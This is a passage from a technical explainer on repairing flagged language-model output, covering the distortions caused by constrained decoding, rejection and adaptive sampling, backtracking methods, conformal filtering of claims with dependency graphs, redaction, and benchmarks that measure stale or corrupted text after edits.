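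No general shortcut exists for computing Φ exactly. Nie and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, proved the same even for the rule "end at exactly this length". Rough estimates can also help only a little. In one test on brackets, looking a single token ahead reduced the distance only from 0.418 to 0.359, while an exact calculation, which is feasible for such a simple language, reduced it to 0.014.

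### What it costs to start over

Rejection sampling achieves the ideal without computing Φ. The model writes a whole answer, and if the answer breaks the rule, the system discards it and has the model start over. The method is exact because permitted answers keep their original odds relative to one another.

The trouble is the number of attempts. If each token has a probability p of being an error, an answer of d tokens is clean with probability (1 − p)^d, so the system needs on average about

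1 / (1 − p)^d

attempts. With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that is roughly 150. Stopping each attempt at its first error helps, but the model still writes about 15,000 tokens to deliver 500. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens raises the number of attempts to about 23,000. When errors are rare the method is cheap: at one error per 10,000 tokens, the 500-token answer needs 1.05 attempts.

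In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), a method that learns from the failures. It begins as constrained decoding but records how much probability it excluded at each step and uses this to correct its estimates of Φ. For example, after one output of 00000, ASAp has recorded that the model almost never ends a string after five zeros. The estimated weight of starting with 0 drops from 0.45 to less than one in a billion, so the next string almost certainly starts with 1.

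ASAp converges on the ideal as the number of outputs grows, but its first output is no better than constrained decoding's, so this version is little use to somebody waiting for one answer. Convergence can also be slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs per problem from Mistral-7B, an open model. On one task, which was to write a small text-handling program, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and constrained decoding 12 times. On another, ASAp was right 69 times and constrained decoding 363 times. ASAp had not converged on that task, and the bias of constrained decoding happened to favour the likeliest output.

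Melcer and colleagues used ASAp in a form that suits a single answer. When an error appears, the system removes that output from the distribution and restarts from the beginning. The answers that get through follow the ideal distribution exactly, but the model has to make each error before the system can rule it out, and long answers have an enormous number of possible errors. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a related method that is equally exact and rules out every opening already known to be invalid.

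### Choosing how far to rewind

Constrained decoding goes back one token after an error, and ASAp goes back to the start. Melcer and colleagues propose Approximately Aligned Decoding, which uses an acceptance test to choose a point in between. When an error appears, the system removes it from the distribution and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens that led to it. It then checks those tokens in order from the beginning. A token stays if it is at least as likely as before. If it has become less likely, it stays with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. When a token fails, the system discards it and everything after it, draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and lets the model continue. The test comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having it check text drafted by a small one.

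In the two-letter example, suppose the model has just written AA. Removing AA lowers the probability of opening with A from 1/2 to 1/3, so the system keeps the first A with probability 2/3 and the output becomes AB. Otherwise it goes back to the start and writes B, followed by either letter. Overall, the system produces AB with probability 5/12, or about 0.42, compared with 0.50 under constrained decoding and an ideal of 0.33.

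The test helps far more in the lopsided version, where B follows A once in 10,000 times. Removing AA takes away nearly all the probability behind the opening A, so that A passes the test only about once in 5,000 times. The probability of AB is about 0.00015, which is close to the ideal 0.0001, compared with 0.5 under constrained decoding.

Some distortion remains because the system runs the test only after an error. When the model writes AB on its first attempt, the system never tests the opening A, although an exact method would sometimes reject it in that case too.

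Melcer and colleagues checked the method on a simulated model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C. They measured distortion by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, and counted the model calls per token delivered. Each cell gives distortion first and calls per token second.

| Banned strings | ASAp | Constrained decoding | Approximately Aligned Decoding |
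|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AAC | 0.0012; 1.04 | 0.0429; 1.00 | 0.0157; 1.01 |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.0014; 1.23 | 0.3836; 1.11 | 0.1540; 1.21 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.0000; 3.64 | 0.1771; 1.67 | 0.0521; 2.14 |

The new method removed about 60% to 70% of the distortion in these three cases. In the middle row it needed almost as much computation as ASAp, so it doesn't always save much on outputs this short. Its advantage over ASAp should grow with length, because restarting a longer output discards more text.

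### Writing without a given letter

Banning a vowel is a severe test because nearly every sentence will break the ban. Melcer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, and banned one vowel at a time, for 25 prompts in total. They ran each prompt with four methods, for up to 200 tokens and 2,000 calls to the model. Four AI researchers, who did not know which method had produced which text, rated 25 outputs each. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and adherence to the spirit of the ban from 1 to 3. Any text containing the banned vowel automatically got 1 for adherence.

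| Method | Quality (1–5) | Spirit of the ban (1–3) | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constrained decoding | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |

Constrained decoding often produced misspelled words instead of words without the banned letter. Asked for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, the model wrote "computionl modeles" and used Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones. With the letter I banned, it gave a tie's measurements in "unches". The model had begun an ordinary word, the software blocked the next letter, and the closest continuation was a misspelling of the same word. A string search for the banned letter does not catch these errors.

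ASAp usually reached the limit of 2,000 calls before it finished a text. Its history of artificial intelligence was only the words "History of Intelligence", and one set of tie instructions stopped at "To create". Its low quality score therefore reflects the call limit as well as the method.

Approximately Aligned Decoding usually went back far enough to choose a different word. It still produced oddities, such as "lilac valms" in a story written without the letter E, and its instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter O, would not produce a knot. The experiment was small, with one rater per text and widely spread scores, but the method scored almost a full point higher on quality than constrained decoding, which fits the simulation's prediction.

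The gap narrows when errors are rare. Melcer and colleagues also had StarCoder2, a coding model, write Python programs while a checker flagged calls to functions that don't exist. Across the whole benchmark, the 15-billion-parameter version passed 30.6% of tests at the first attempt with no restriction, 30.8% with constrained decoding, and 31.6% with either ASAp or the new method. On the fifth of tasks where the methods produced different programs, constrained decoding scored 22.1%, the new method 25.9%, and ASAp 26.1%. On those tasks, the new method made 8% more model calls than the number of tokens it produced, compared with 56% more for ASAp.

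### Going back before the error happens

AdapTrack applies a similar acceptance test but runs it sooner. After each token, the system checks every possible next token to measure how much of the model's probability falls on banned ones before the model writes any of them. In the PyTorch example, 99.59% of the probability after "matrix_" falls on the banned "rank". The recalculated probability of opening with "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the system accepts the word less than 1% of the time. It usually goes back and generates a different opening, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

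In the two-letter example this gives exactly 1/3 to each permitted output, because every opening A is now tested, whether or not another A would have followed. In longer texts the match is limited by what the system has explored so far, because it treats any branch it hasn't visited as entirely valid. A ban deep in one of those branches can still distort the result.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions that the TensorFlow library has moved to longer names. Only the checker, not the prompt, had information about which version was installed. With the new version installed, the model DeepSeek Coder gave the exact name on its first attempt 5.97% of the time without help, 10.98% with constrained decoding and 50.60% with AdapTrack. The model had evidently learned both names, but constrained decoding kept it from going back once it had started writing the old one.

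That dataset was built to expose the problem, so smaller gains elsewhere are to be expected. On 1,000 real files from the code-sharing site GitHub, constrained decoding found the right name in 30% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, while AdapTrack found it in 41% to 49%. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, AdapTrack's gain at the first attempt ranged from 0.6 to 5 percentage points.

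AdapTrack added modest computation, calling the model about 20% more often than constrained decoding when the old library version was installed and about 60% more often with the new one. Li and colleagues also capped how far it could rewind. Two tokens was roughly enough for the real files, and four to eight for the harder artificial set. In CARE's safety rollbacks, by contrast, a longer buffer brought large gains. The checker catches an error in a function name within a few tokens, but an answer may have turned harmful a sentence or more before it is detected.

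### Correcting the odds in advance

The system doesn't need to rewind if it can estimate Φ well enough to steer the model on the first pass. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) get this estimate from the parser, the program that tracks where a text stands in a grammar. Constrained decoding already runs a parser to decide which tokens to block. Their method, SHIM, collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and labels every step by whether the finished output was valid. It then fits a small statistical model that predicts validity from the parser's state, any half-finished word and the candidate token. Fitting takes at most five minutes per grammar. During generation, the system multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

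The simplest full version of SHIM came closer to the ideal than constrained decoding on 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas. It averaged 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for constrained decoding and 16.62 for ASAp. It may be faster than constrained decoding because it avoids openings that force a long, awkward ending. In a small pilot, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return a first valid output. The method in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which refines its samples over repeated proposals, was 2.4 to 20 times slower.

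SHIM was closer to the ideal than constrained decoding on three of four database queries and further away on the fourth, the only one that combined tables. Four queries are too few to settle much, but the speed difference is clear. On the full query grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output and SHIM needed three to four seconds. Özgü and colleagues measured closeness to the model's own distribution and did not test whether the queries returned the right data.

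For flagged passages in ordinary prose, the choice of method depends on the monitor. SHIM needs a grammar, and AdapTrack needs a checker fast enough to judge thousands of candidate tokens at every step. Even for typed program code, Li and colleagues had to check only the likelier tokens to save time. A guard model or a fact-checker would be too slow for this. Approximately Aligned Decoding needs a verdict only on text the model has written, so it looks like the easiest of the three to pair with such a monitor. In these experiments, the closest thing to such a monitor is the checker for non-existent functions.

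Two obstacles remain. Melcer and colleagues assume that later text can never correct an error, which is false when a guard blocks "how to overdose" before the rest of the sentence shows that the passage is about prevention. The acceptance test can also send the system back to any earlier token, including one already on the user's screen. A streaming service would have to limit the rewind to the length of its buffer and accept the resulting distortion.

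### When the text after the gap stays

Everything so far discards whatever followed the error. Infilling and diffusion remasking keep it, and the ideal then has to take the suffix into account. Let s be a candidate for the gap. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the correct distribution as proportional to the probability of the whole text, prefix, candidate and suffix together. Written as two factors, it is

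P(s | prefix, suffix) ∝ P(s | prefix) × P(suffix | prefix, s)

The first factor is how likely the model is to write s after the prefix. The second is how likely it would then be to write the suffix the system kept. If a rule also bans some candidates, they get zero probability and the probabilities of the others are rescaled as before.

Take a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", with a sentence missing in between. Suppose the model has two candidates:

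| Candidate | From the prefix | Suffix given candidate | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She sat by her empty bowl. | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| She ate a mouse. | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

A model writing from left to right would choose the empty bowl four times out of five and leave the ending unexplained. If the model also takes the ending into account, the mouse becomes the more likely choice, because the ending is 40 times as likely after the mouse as after the bowl.

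When the gap has only a few plausible fillers, as with a date or a number, a system can score each one this way. For longer gaps, *Meet in the Middle* (2023) points out that finding the most probable filler takes time exponential in the filler's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a gap of three tokens has 125 trillion possible fillers. Pachet and Roy show that exact sampling is no easier in the worst case. Keeping the text before the gap needs no extra computation, since the model simply continues from it. Keeping the text after the gap means conditioning on tokens the model has not yet reached, which requires a sum over every possible filler.

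Practical systems therefore use approximations. The usual training method moves the middle of a document to the end. According to *Meet in the Middle*, this balances the prefix and suffix poorly, because models rely heavily on the last few tokens they have read and one of the two has to be further from the text being generated.

Hu, Jain and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to write fillers with a frequency proportional to the formula, using the probability of the complete text as the score. In a test on five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing, GPT-4 rated this model's fillers 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for a model trained on example fillers and 2.4 for one that was only prompted. The fillers were also closer to the original sentences. The models were small by current standards, but the result supports the formula's main prediction, that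 a filler connects the text before and after it better when the choice of filler takes the ending into account.

That is a benefit only if the ending is worth keeping. In the hall example, the system might add the venue's records to the prompt, so that from the prefix alone the model gives the true figure, 180, a probability of 0.8 and the flagged figure, 240, a probability of 0.2. The kept suffix includes the claim that all 210 guests will fit. If the model would write that with probability 0.01 after 180 and 0.4 after 240, the arithmetic is the same as in the table, and the true figure ends up with a probability of 0.09 and the false one with 0.91. The calculation is correct, but it favors 240 because that figure better explains the kept claim, which is false.

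Barring 240 has a limited effect because other numbers above 210 fit the suffix about equally well. One that started out 40 times less likely than 180 would end up equally likely, and there are many such numbers. More training of the kind Hu, Jain and colleagues describe would not help. They note that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't change the knowledge itself, so it doesn't address hallucination.

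The suffix factor may be more useful as a warning. If the system inserts 180 from the records and then scores the old suffix, the suffix's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.01. A drop that large suggests that the sentences after the gap were written for a different number and also need replacing.

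## Does an argument survive when flagged claims are deleted?

Deleting a flagged claim can leave behind text that depended on it. However, deletion adds no new statement that could be wrong, and it can come with a statistical guarantee about the text that remains.

### Claim filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to delete claims with a controlled error rate. After a model writes an answer, a second prompt splits it into short claims. The system scores each claim for how likely it is to be true, deletes those below a threshold, and has a model merge the rest back into prose. In one of the better scoring methods, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and a claim scored higher the more of them supported it.

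The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a technique that sets cut-offs using examples with known answers. People first label every claim in n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer i, let rᵢ be the lowest threshold from which upwards every surviving claim is true. For a target error rate α, the system sorts these values and takes

q̂ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of r₁, …, rₙ

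where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.1, this is the 46th smallest value. In each new answer, the system keeps only the claims that score at least q̂.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its own r is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 46 in 51 chance, or 90.2%, of being no higher than q̂, and in that case every claim the filter keeps is true. In general,

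1 − α ≤ P(every kept claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two values tie. Both limits assume that merging the claims back into prose neither adds nor drops any. The guarantee holds even with poor scores, but poor scores raise the threshold, so the filter deletes more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For short biographies, deleting roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On competition maths, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised the share by about 15 points.

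### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over questions. If easy and hard questions were equally common, a filter with a 90% target could be right on 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Someone reading a single answer can't tell which rate applies. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, factuality had a standard deviation of about nine points across splits.

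An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for systems that search for documents before answering. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a 95% target, and 60 questions from each of three datasets. On real Google queries, only 17% of answers kept any claims, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. Counting empty answers as successes raises the total to about 98%, which is above the target. But only about 15% of questions got a non-empty, fully supported answer, compared with 65% without the filter.

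The losses were smaller on trivia questions, where 51% kept at least one claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports similar losses with older models on questions that need several searches, with between 4% and 31% of claims surviving at the same target.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose a more useful measure. They count how many of the answers that contained enough correct information before filtering still do afterwards. They also tested calibration examples that don't match the answers. With thresholds set on GPT-4's claims, answers from the small open model Qwen3-4B could fall below the promised factuality, most clearly in maths. Factuality also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration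 set restored factuality, but left many more answers empty.

### A true step with nothing under it

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers claims one at a time, and an argument needs more than that. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, illustrate this with a maths problem. The points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) all lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The model's solution has eight steps:

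1. The slope is −3/2, from the second and third points.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2), from the first two points.
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving this gives p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. Solving this gives q = −16.5.
8. Therefore p + q = −8.5.

Step 7 is wrong. Multiplying both sides of step 6 by 11 gives q + 5 = −16.5, so q is −21.5 and the sum is −13.5. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter correctly removes steps 7 and 8, but it also removes step 2 and keeps step 3. The reader now sees "setting these equal" with only one slope given, and an expression containing p with no explanation of where it came from. The result still counts as a success by the filter's standard because every remaining claim is true.

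Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims meets it if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question, and a body of accepted facts. Which facts are accepted depends on the task. For example, someone solving a problem can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the problem is to prove it.

### Filtering along the dependencies

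To apply this standard, the system needs to track which claims rest on which. It builds a deducibility graph, in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from a claim to any claim that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through others. Filtering then works as follows:

1. The system gives each claim a risk score, again based on how often the claim appears in alternative answers. One version also takes into account the scores of the claims that depend on it.
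2. For each possible cut-off, the system keeps the claims whose risk is no higher than the cut-off.
3. It then deletes any kept claim that has lost an ancestor.
4. On the calibration answers, it finds how far the cut-off can rise before one of the resulting sets fails the coherence test. The quantile rule turns these limits into a single cut-off for new answers.

In the straight-line problem, this keeps steps 2 and 3 together. It loses one true claim, but none of the remaining steps depends on it.

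Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a simpler design, which runs the original filter and then deletes any claims left without support. The output was coherent, but the second round of deletions came after calibration, so factuality exceeded the requested level and more claims were removed than necessary.

In the earlier hall answer, the graph filter deletes the capacity claim and the two conclusions that depend on it. This removes stale conclusions that a filter judging each claim separately might have kept, but it leaves the planner without an answer.

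### What the coherent filter keeps

On problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, the graph filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping roughly 80% of the claims ("80% or more" in the abstract, "close to 80%" in the results section). At 85% factuality, it kept nearly 90% of them. The original filter missed its targets when people judged its output for coherent factuality. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, the graph filter was slightly off its targets.

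A coherent answer can still lack a conclusion. One problem was to find the smallest number at which a square root is defined. The original filter kept the correct answer, 11/2, but deleted the step just before it. The graph filter kept that step but deleted the answer. Overall, though, the same share of error-free outputs from each filter, 64% with a 90% target, contained a correct final answer.

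Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested whether coherent outputs are easier to check. They gave filtered solutions to two language models and asked whether each contained an error. When GPT-4 wrote the solutions and GPT-4o judged them, replacing the original filter with the graph filter reduced the share wrongly marked as faulty from 32% to 17% and missed errors from 5% to 2%. The other three pairings of writer and judge also favored the graph filter. The test included no human checkers, so it supports a claim only about language models as checkers.

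In another test, GPT had to complete the solution from the question and the surviving steps. The table shows how often the new solution contained an error. Without any surviving steps to build on, the rate was 28%.

| Filter's target factuality | After the original filter | After the graph filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 16.56% | 10.88% |
| 85% | 18.84% | 14% |

This makes the graph filter look like a good first stage for a repair, with the model rewriting whatever the filter removed. However, *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from the same kind of filter on three smaller models. It compares pruning a finished solution with stopping the model as soon as the estimated risk of its reasoning crosses a calibrated threshold. The models could also take further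 reasoning steps to refine their solutions. Pruning made 39% to 77% of the originally correct answers wrong, compared with 3% to 45% for early stopping.

Stopping also fixed more of the wrong answers than pruning did in all six comparisons. On school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected 43% of its wrong answers after stopping and 12% after pruning. Two of the three models answered only 50 questions per test, but the Llama model answered 500 school maths questions and still showed a large gap.

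The two experiments differ in their models and procedures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A weaker model may well struggle to complete a solution with missing steps, while early stopping always leaves an unbroken sequence from the start. But early stopping also discards every later step, including sound ones. In the straight-line problem, stopping at a fault in step 4 would also remove steps 5 and 6, which don't depend on it. With a 90% target, Wang and colleagues' method kept only 27% of the steps on the school maths problems.

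Deleting the steps that depend on a flagged step can also magnify the effect of a bad score. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes how the graph filter deleted all twelve steps of a solution, although every step was correct. The solution used Vieta's formulas, a valid shortcut for finding sums and products of roots. That shortcut rarely appeared in the model's alternative answers, so key steps scored zero, and the filter also deleted the steps that relied on them. At strict targets, this kind of scoring removed up to 60% of true claims.

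Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scoring function that also uses a claim's position in the graph and its consistency with its ancestors. It kept nine of the twelve steps. With a 97% target on MATH, it retained 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73, but a typical solution has seven claims, so most were still deleted. On FELM, the older score kept more claims at some middle targets.

### Where the graph comes from

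All of this relies on a graph that a language model generates. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, a numbered list of claims and some worked examples, and asked which claims rely on which. They checked ten of its graphs by hand. The graphs averaged 1.8 edits away from an ideal graph, and all ten met the conditions the theory requires. Graphs by the open model Llama-3.1-70B averaged 10.7 edits away, and only four in ten met the conditions. When Llama produced a circular graph, they replaced it with a simple chain in which each claim depends on the one before.

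GPT-4o's graphs worked better than ideal hand-made ones in a comparison on ten problems, probably because GPT-4o also drew arrows between faulty claims. Suppose a model makes an algebra mistake and then derives something from it that happens to be true. With the ideal graph, the true claim can remain, whereas GPT-4o's graph links it to the mistake, so the two tend to be deleted together.

The guarantee can hold even with a bad graph. If people judge whole sets of claims for coherence during calibration, a poor graph fails more often, and the threshold becomes stricter to compensate. This is slow because one answer can produce many sets. A faster method is to judge each claim once, assuming that its ancestors are true, and rely on the graph for coherence. On MATH, thresholds set with these per-claim labels still met their targets when people judged the resulting sets as a whole. FELM had only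 per-claim labels, which may partly explain why its results were slightly off.

The method also needs text with a logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained cycles. A person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession, or vice versa. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions, which are probably where a reader most needs help tracing which claims depend on which.

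### Regenerating instead of deleting

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) adapts the graph method to scientific text and replaces deletion with rewriting. The system checks each claim as the model produces it, using fixed rules for laws such as conservation of energy, a neural model that assesses whether the claim makes sense, and a comparison of the words with any formulas or images. If the estimated risk is too high, the system drops the claim and asks the model for another step based only on the claims that have passed. In the paper's example, a model solving a problem about a block on a slope writes that the normal force does work. The system rejects this claim and has the model continue from the verified steps. Because the system rejects a claim before the model writes any later steps, removing it can't leave a later step without support.

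On PhyX, a set of physics problems, Mo and colleagues report that their full system raised accuracy from a baseline of 45.8% to 50.1%, and the share of scientifically valid output from 76.8% to 91.7%. The evidence for the graph is weak, because a version with the step-by-step checking and scientific rules but no graph scored higher on both measures (53.1% and 92.1%). The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4's accuracy, 43.5% and 45.8%, and the full system beat the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.3 points. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.2% and the full system 48.9%. Each problem took an average of 53 seconds and about 16 checks.

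Rewriting also complicates the guarantee because it keeps producing new claims, while a filter that only deletes can rely on labels for claims the model has already made. The conformal argument applies only if the calibration answers go through the same checking and rewriting as the new answers.

### Gaps and placeholders

The filters described so far remove claims without leaving a mark, which can change an answer's meaning even when every sentence is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 explains that the name John Estes may refer to any of four people and that it needs more information. The filtered answer accurately describes only one of them, a blues guitarist, and gives no hint that the name is ambiguous. Redaction would avoid this, because a note such as "[three other entries removed]" would show that there were more candidates.

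A visible gap can also help a reader finish the work. Another of their examples asks for the sum i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly gave the middle term as i. The filter removed that claim, and the merged answer ends with i + i⁻²⁵ + i. The unevaluated term shows what is missing, and a reader who works out that it equals −i gets the right total, i.

Deletions damage ordinary prose more easily because so many of its words refer to other words. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats a claim as standing on its own if a reader can understand it in isolation and it means the same in isolation as in context. One filtered biography in Mohri and Hashimoto's paper fails the first condition. GPT-4 had written that a para-athlete had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filter dropped the sentence about polio, so in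 the new version he pursues sport "despite his condition" when no condition has been mentioned.

Placeholders keep some of this structure. A tag like {NAME} shows that a person's name was removed, which a plain black bar doesn't. But if a report reads "{NAME} lent money to {NAME}, and {NAME} never paid it back," the reader can't tell who owes whom. Numbered tags such as {NAME_1} and {NAME_2} remove this ambiguity, but they also link all the document's details about each person, which makes that person easier to identify.

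The phrase "despite his condition" reveals that the athlete has a condition but not which one. The infilling formula from the previous section shows how much the surrounding text reveals. Suppose a redacted letter says that the writer lives in {TOWN} and takes the ferry to work, and a reader starts with twenty equally likely towns. If only two of them have a ferry, the probability of the right one rises from 5% to 50%. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* uses a model to make this kind of guess.

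To hide a detail, a system must also find the passages that depend on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a tool, DeLLM, that does this for a chat assistant's stored messages. If a user asks the assistant to forget that they live in Paris, the tool can list the messages that match the request and those that depend on them, give a reason for each, and ask the user to confirm. It deletes whole messages, so deleting a long one can also remove unrelated details. Storing each sentence separately would reduce that loss.

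A filter that protects secrets has to check more claims than one that removes errors. An error filter deletes a false claim and any claims that depend on it, but keeps the claims it was derived from, and readers may be able to work out the missing claim from those. In the straight-line problem, the graph filter deletes the wrong value of q but keeps −3/2 = (q + 5)/11, which gives q = −21.5. For a maths student, that equation is the most useful part of the filtered answer. If q were confidential, such as somebody's salary, the system would also have to delete the equation and at least one of the two slopes that produce it.

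## Does correcting one fact leave the rest of the answer true?

Replacing a wrong fact avoids the gaps that deletion leaves, but the repaired answer can still contain errors that depended on the old fact, or unintended changes to other parts of the text. The monitor may also have flagged a correct fact, in which case the "correction" introduces an error.

### Sentences that still fit the old fact

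To measure stale claims, a researcher has to know in advance which sentences an edit should affect. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) makes this possible by generating its documents. A program writes an invented research paper from a fact graph, which lists the paper's facts, the facts that follow from them, and the sentences that rely on each one. A language model then rewords the sentences to sound more natural. These links are known from the start, unlike those in the deducibility graphs used to filter maths solutions, which a model had to infer from finished text.

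In one item, the edit reduces the number of documents in a dataset from 215 to 80. The graph links that number to the dataset's size category, which has to change from medium-scale to small-scale. Sentences can depend on such a fact in four ways:

| Type of dependence | Example wording |
|---|---|
| States the number | "across 215 paper-like documents" |
| Uses the standard label | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" |
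| Uses a paraphrase from a fixed list | "of intermediate scope" |
| Uses a free paraphrase | "spanning a few hundred items" |

Suppose an answer gives a count as "215" and elsewhere describes it as "a few hundred items". Replacing every "215" with "80" leaves the second phrase in place, where it is now false, and a search for the old number won't find it.

The benchmark measures how many directly targeted sentences give the new value, how many dependent sentences the model updated correctly, and how many unrelated sentences it damaged. Each of the 122 items has about 16 dependent sentences. About four of them are hard cases, which use one of the two kinds of paraphrase.

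Kruthof had five language models return a full revised version of each paper. They updated between 14.8% and 70.5% of the hard cases, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. All five did far better when a sentence contained the number or the standard label. Of the 461 hard cases, Opus left 111 unchanged or made only cosmetic changes. The scoring was slightly harsh because it gave no credit for 17 sentences that Opus had rightly deleted. Another Claude model judged 295 of Opus's 325 successes, because simple text matching could not confirm them. On a small sample of hard cases, that model's verdicts agreed closely with those of an outside human rater.

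Kruthof also ran two simple programs for comparison. The first edited only the sentences that the instruction targeted, and it updated 4.1% of the dependent sentences, counting easy and hard cases together. The second replaced the old value throughout the paper and updated 75.0%. A repair tool that changes only the flagged span would probably do about as badly as the first program, so searching the rest of the answer for the old value is an easy improvement.

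The way a model delivers its edit also seems to matter. A model can rewrite the full paper, return only the sentences it wants to change (patches), or write a short plan before rewriting. Opus updated 70.5% of hard cases without a plan and 55.5% with one. Planning led it to correct 34 paraphrased sentences it had otherwise missed, but also to miss 106 it had otherwise got right. GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern. Kruthof suggests that the plan may omit sentences, make the model too cautious or take up too much of its context, but the data do not distinguish between these explanations. A plan that omits sentences would have the same weakness as a flag that covers too little text.

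Patches are the closest of the three to partial regeneration, but the evidence on them is weak. They appear in a second test that mixes easy and hard cases, where Kruthof reports these results:

| Editor | Method | Dependent sentences updated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Full rewrite | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Full rewrite | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | Plan, then rewrite | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patches | 77.3% |
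| Simple program | Find and replace | 75.0% |

Only Haiku used patches, so the low score could come from the method or the model. The comparison between planning and direct rewriting is more reliable because Opus did both.

These papers are synthetic, and models might do better or worse on real ones, but the kind of dependence they test is common. Kruthof had a model examine 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets, and it found descriptions that depended on a number in 74 of them. Chat answers contain similar phrases. If a monitor corrects a hall's capacity from 240 to 180, a later remark that the venue is "comfortably big enough" is stale too, although it contains no number.

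### Changes nobody asked for

A model that rewrites the whole text can update every sentence that depends on the corrected fact, but it can damage any other sentence. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up over a long series of edits. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and gave 19 models editing tasks that a second instruction could undo.

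For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference is an error, and nobody has to write a correct answer for each task. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in all.

A separate program for each field compared the final document with the original. In a recipe, for example, it ignored a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but penalised a change to 800 g. The table shows how much of the original four of the models preserved:

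| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |

Most of the loss happens suddenly, in occasional round trips where the score drops by at least ten points. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had at least one such drop, and these drops accounted for 86% of the content it lost. Someone who checks only two or three edits may therefore see nearly perfect results and miss the one that badly damages the document.

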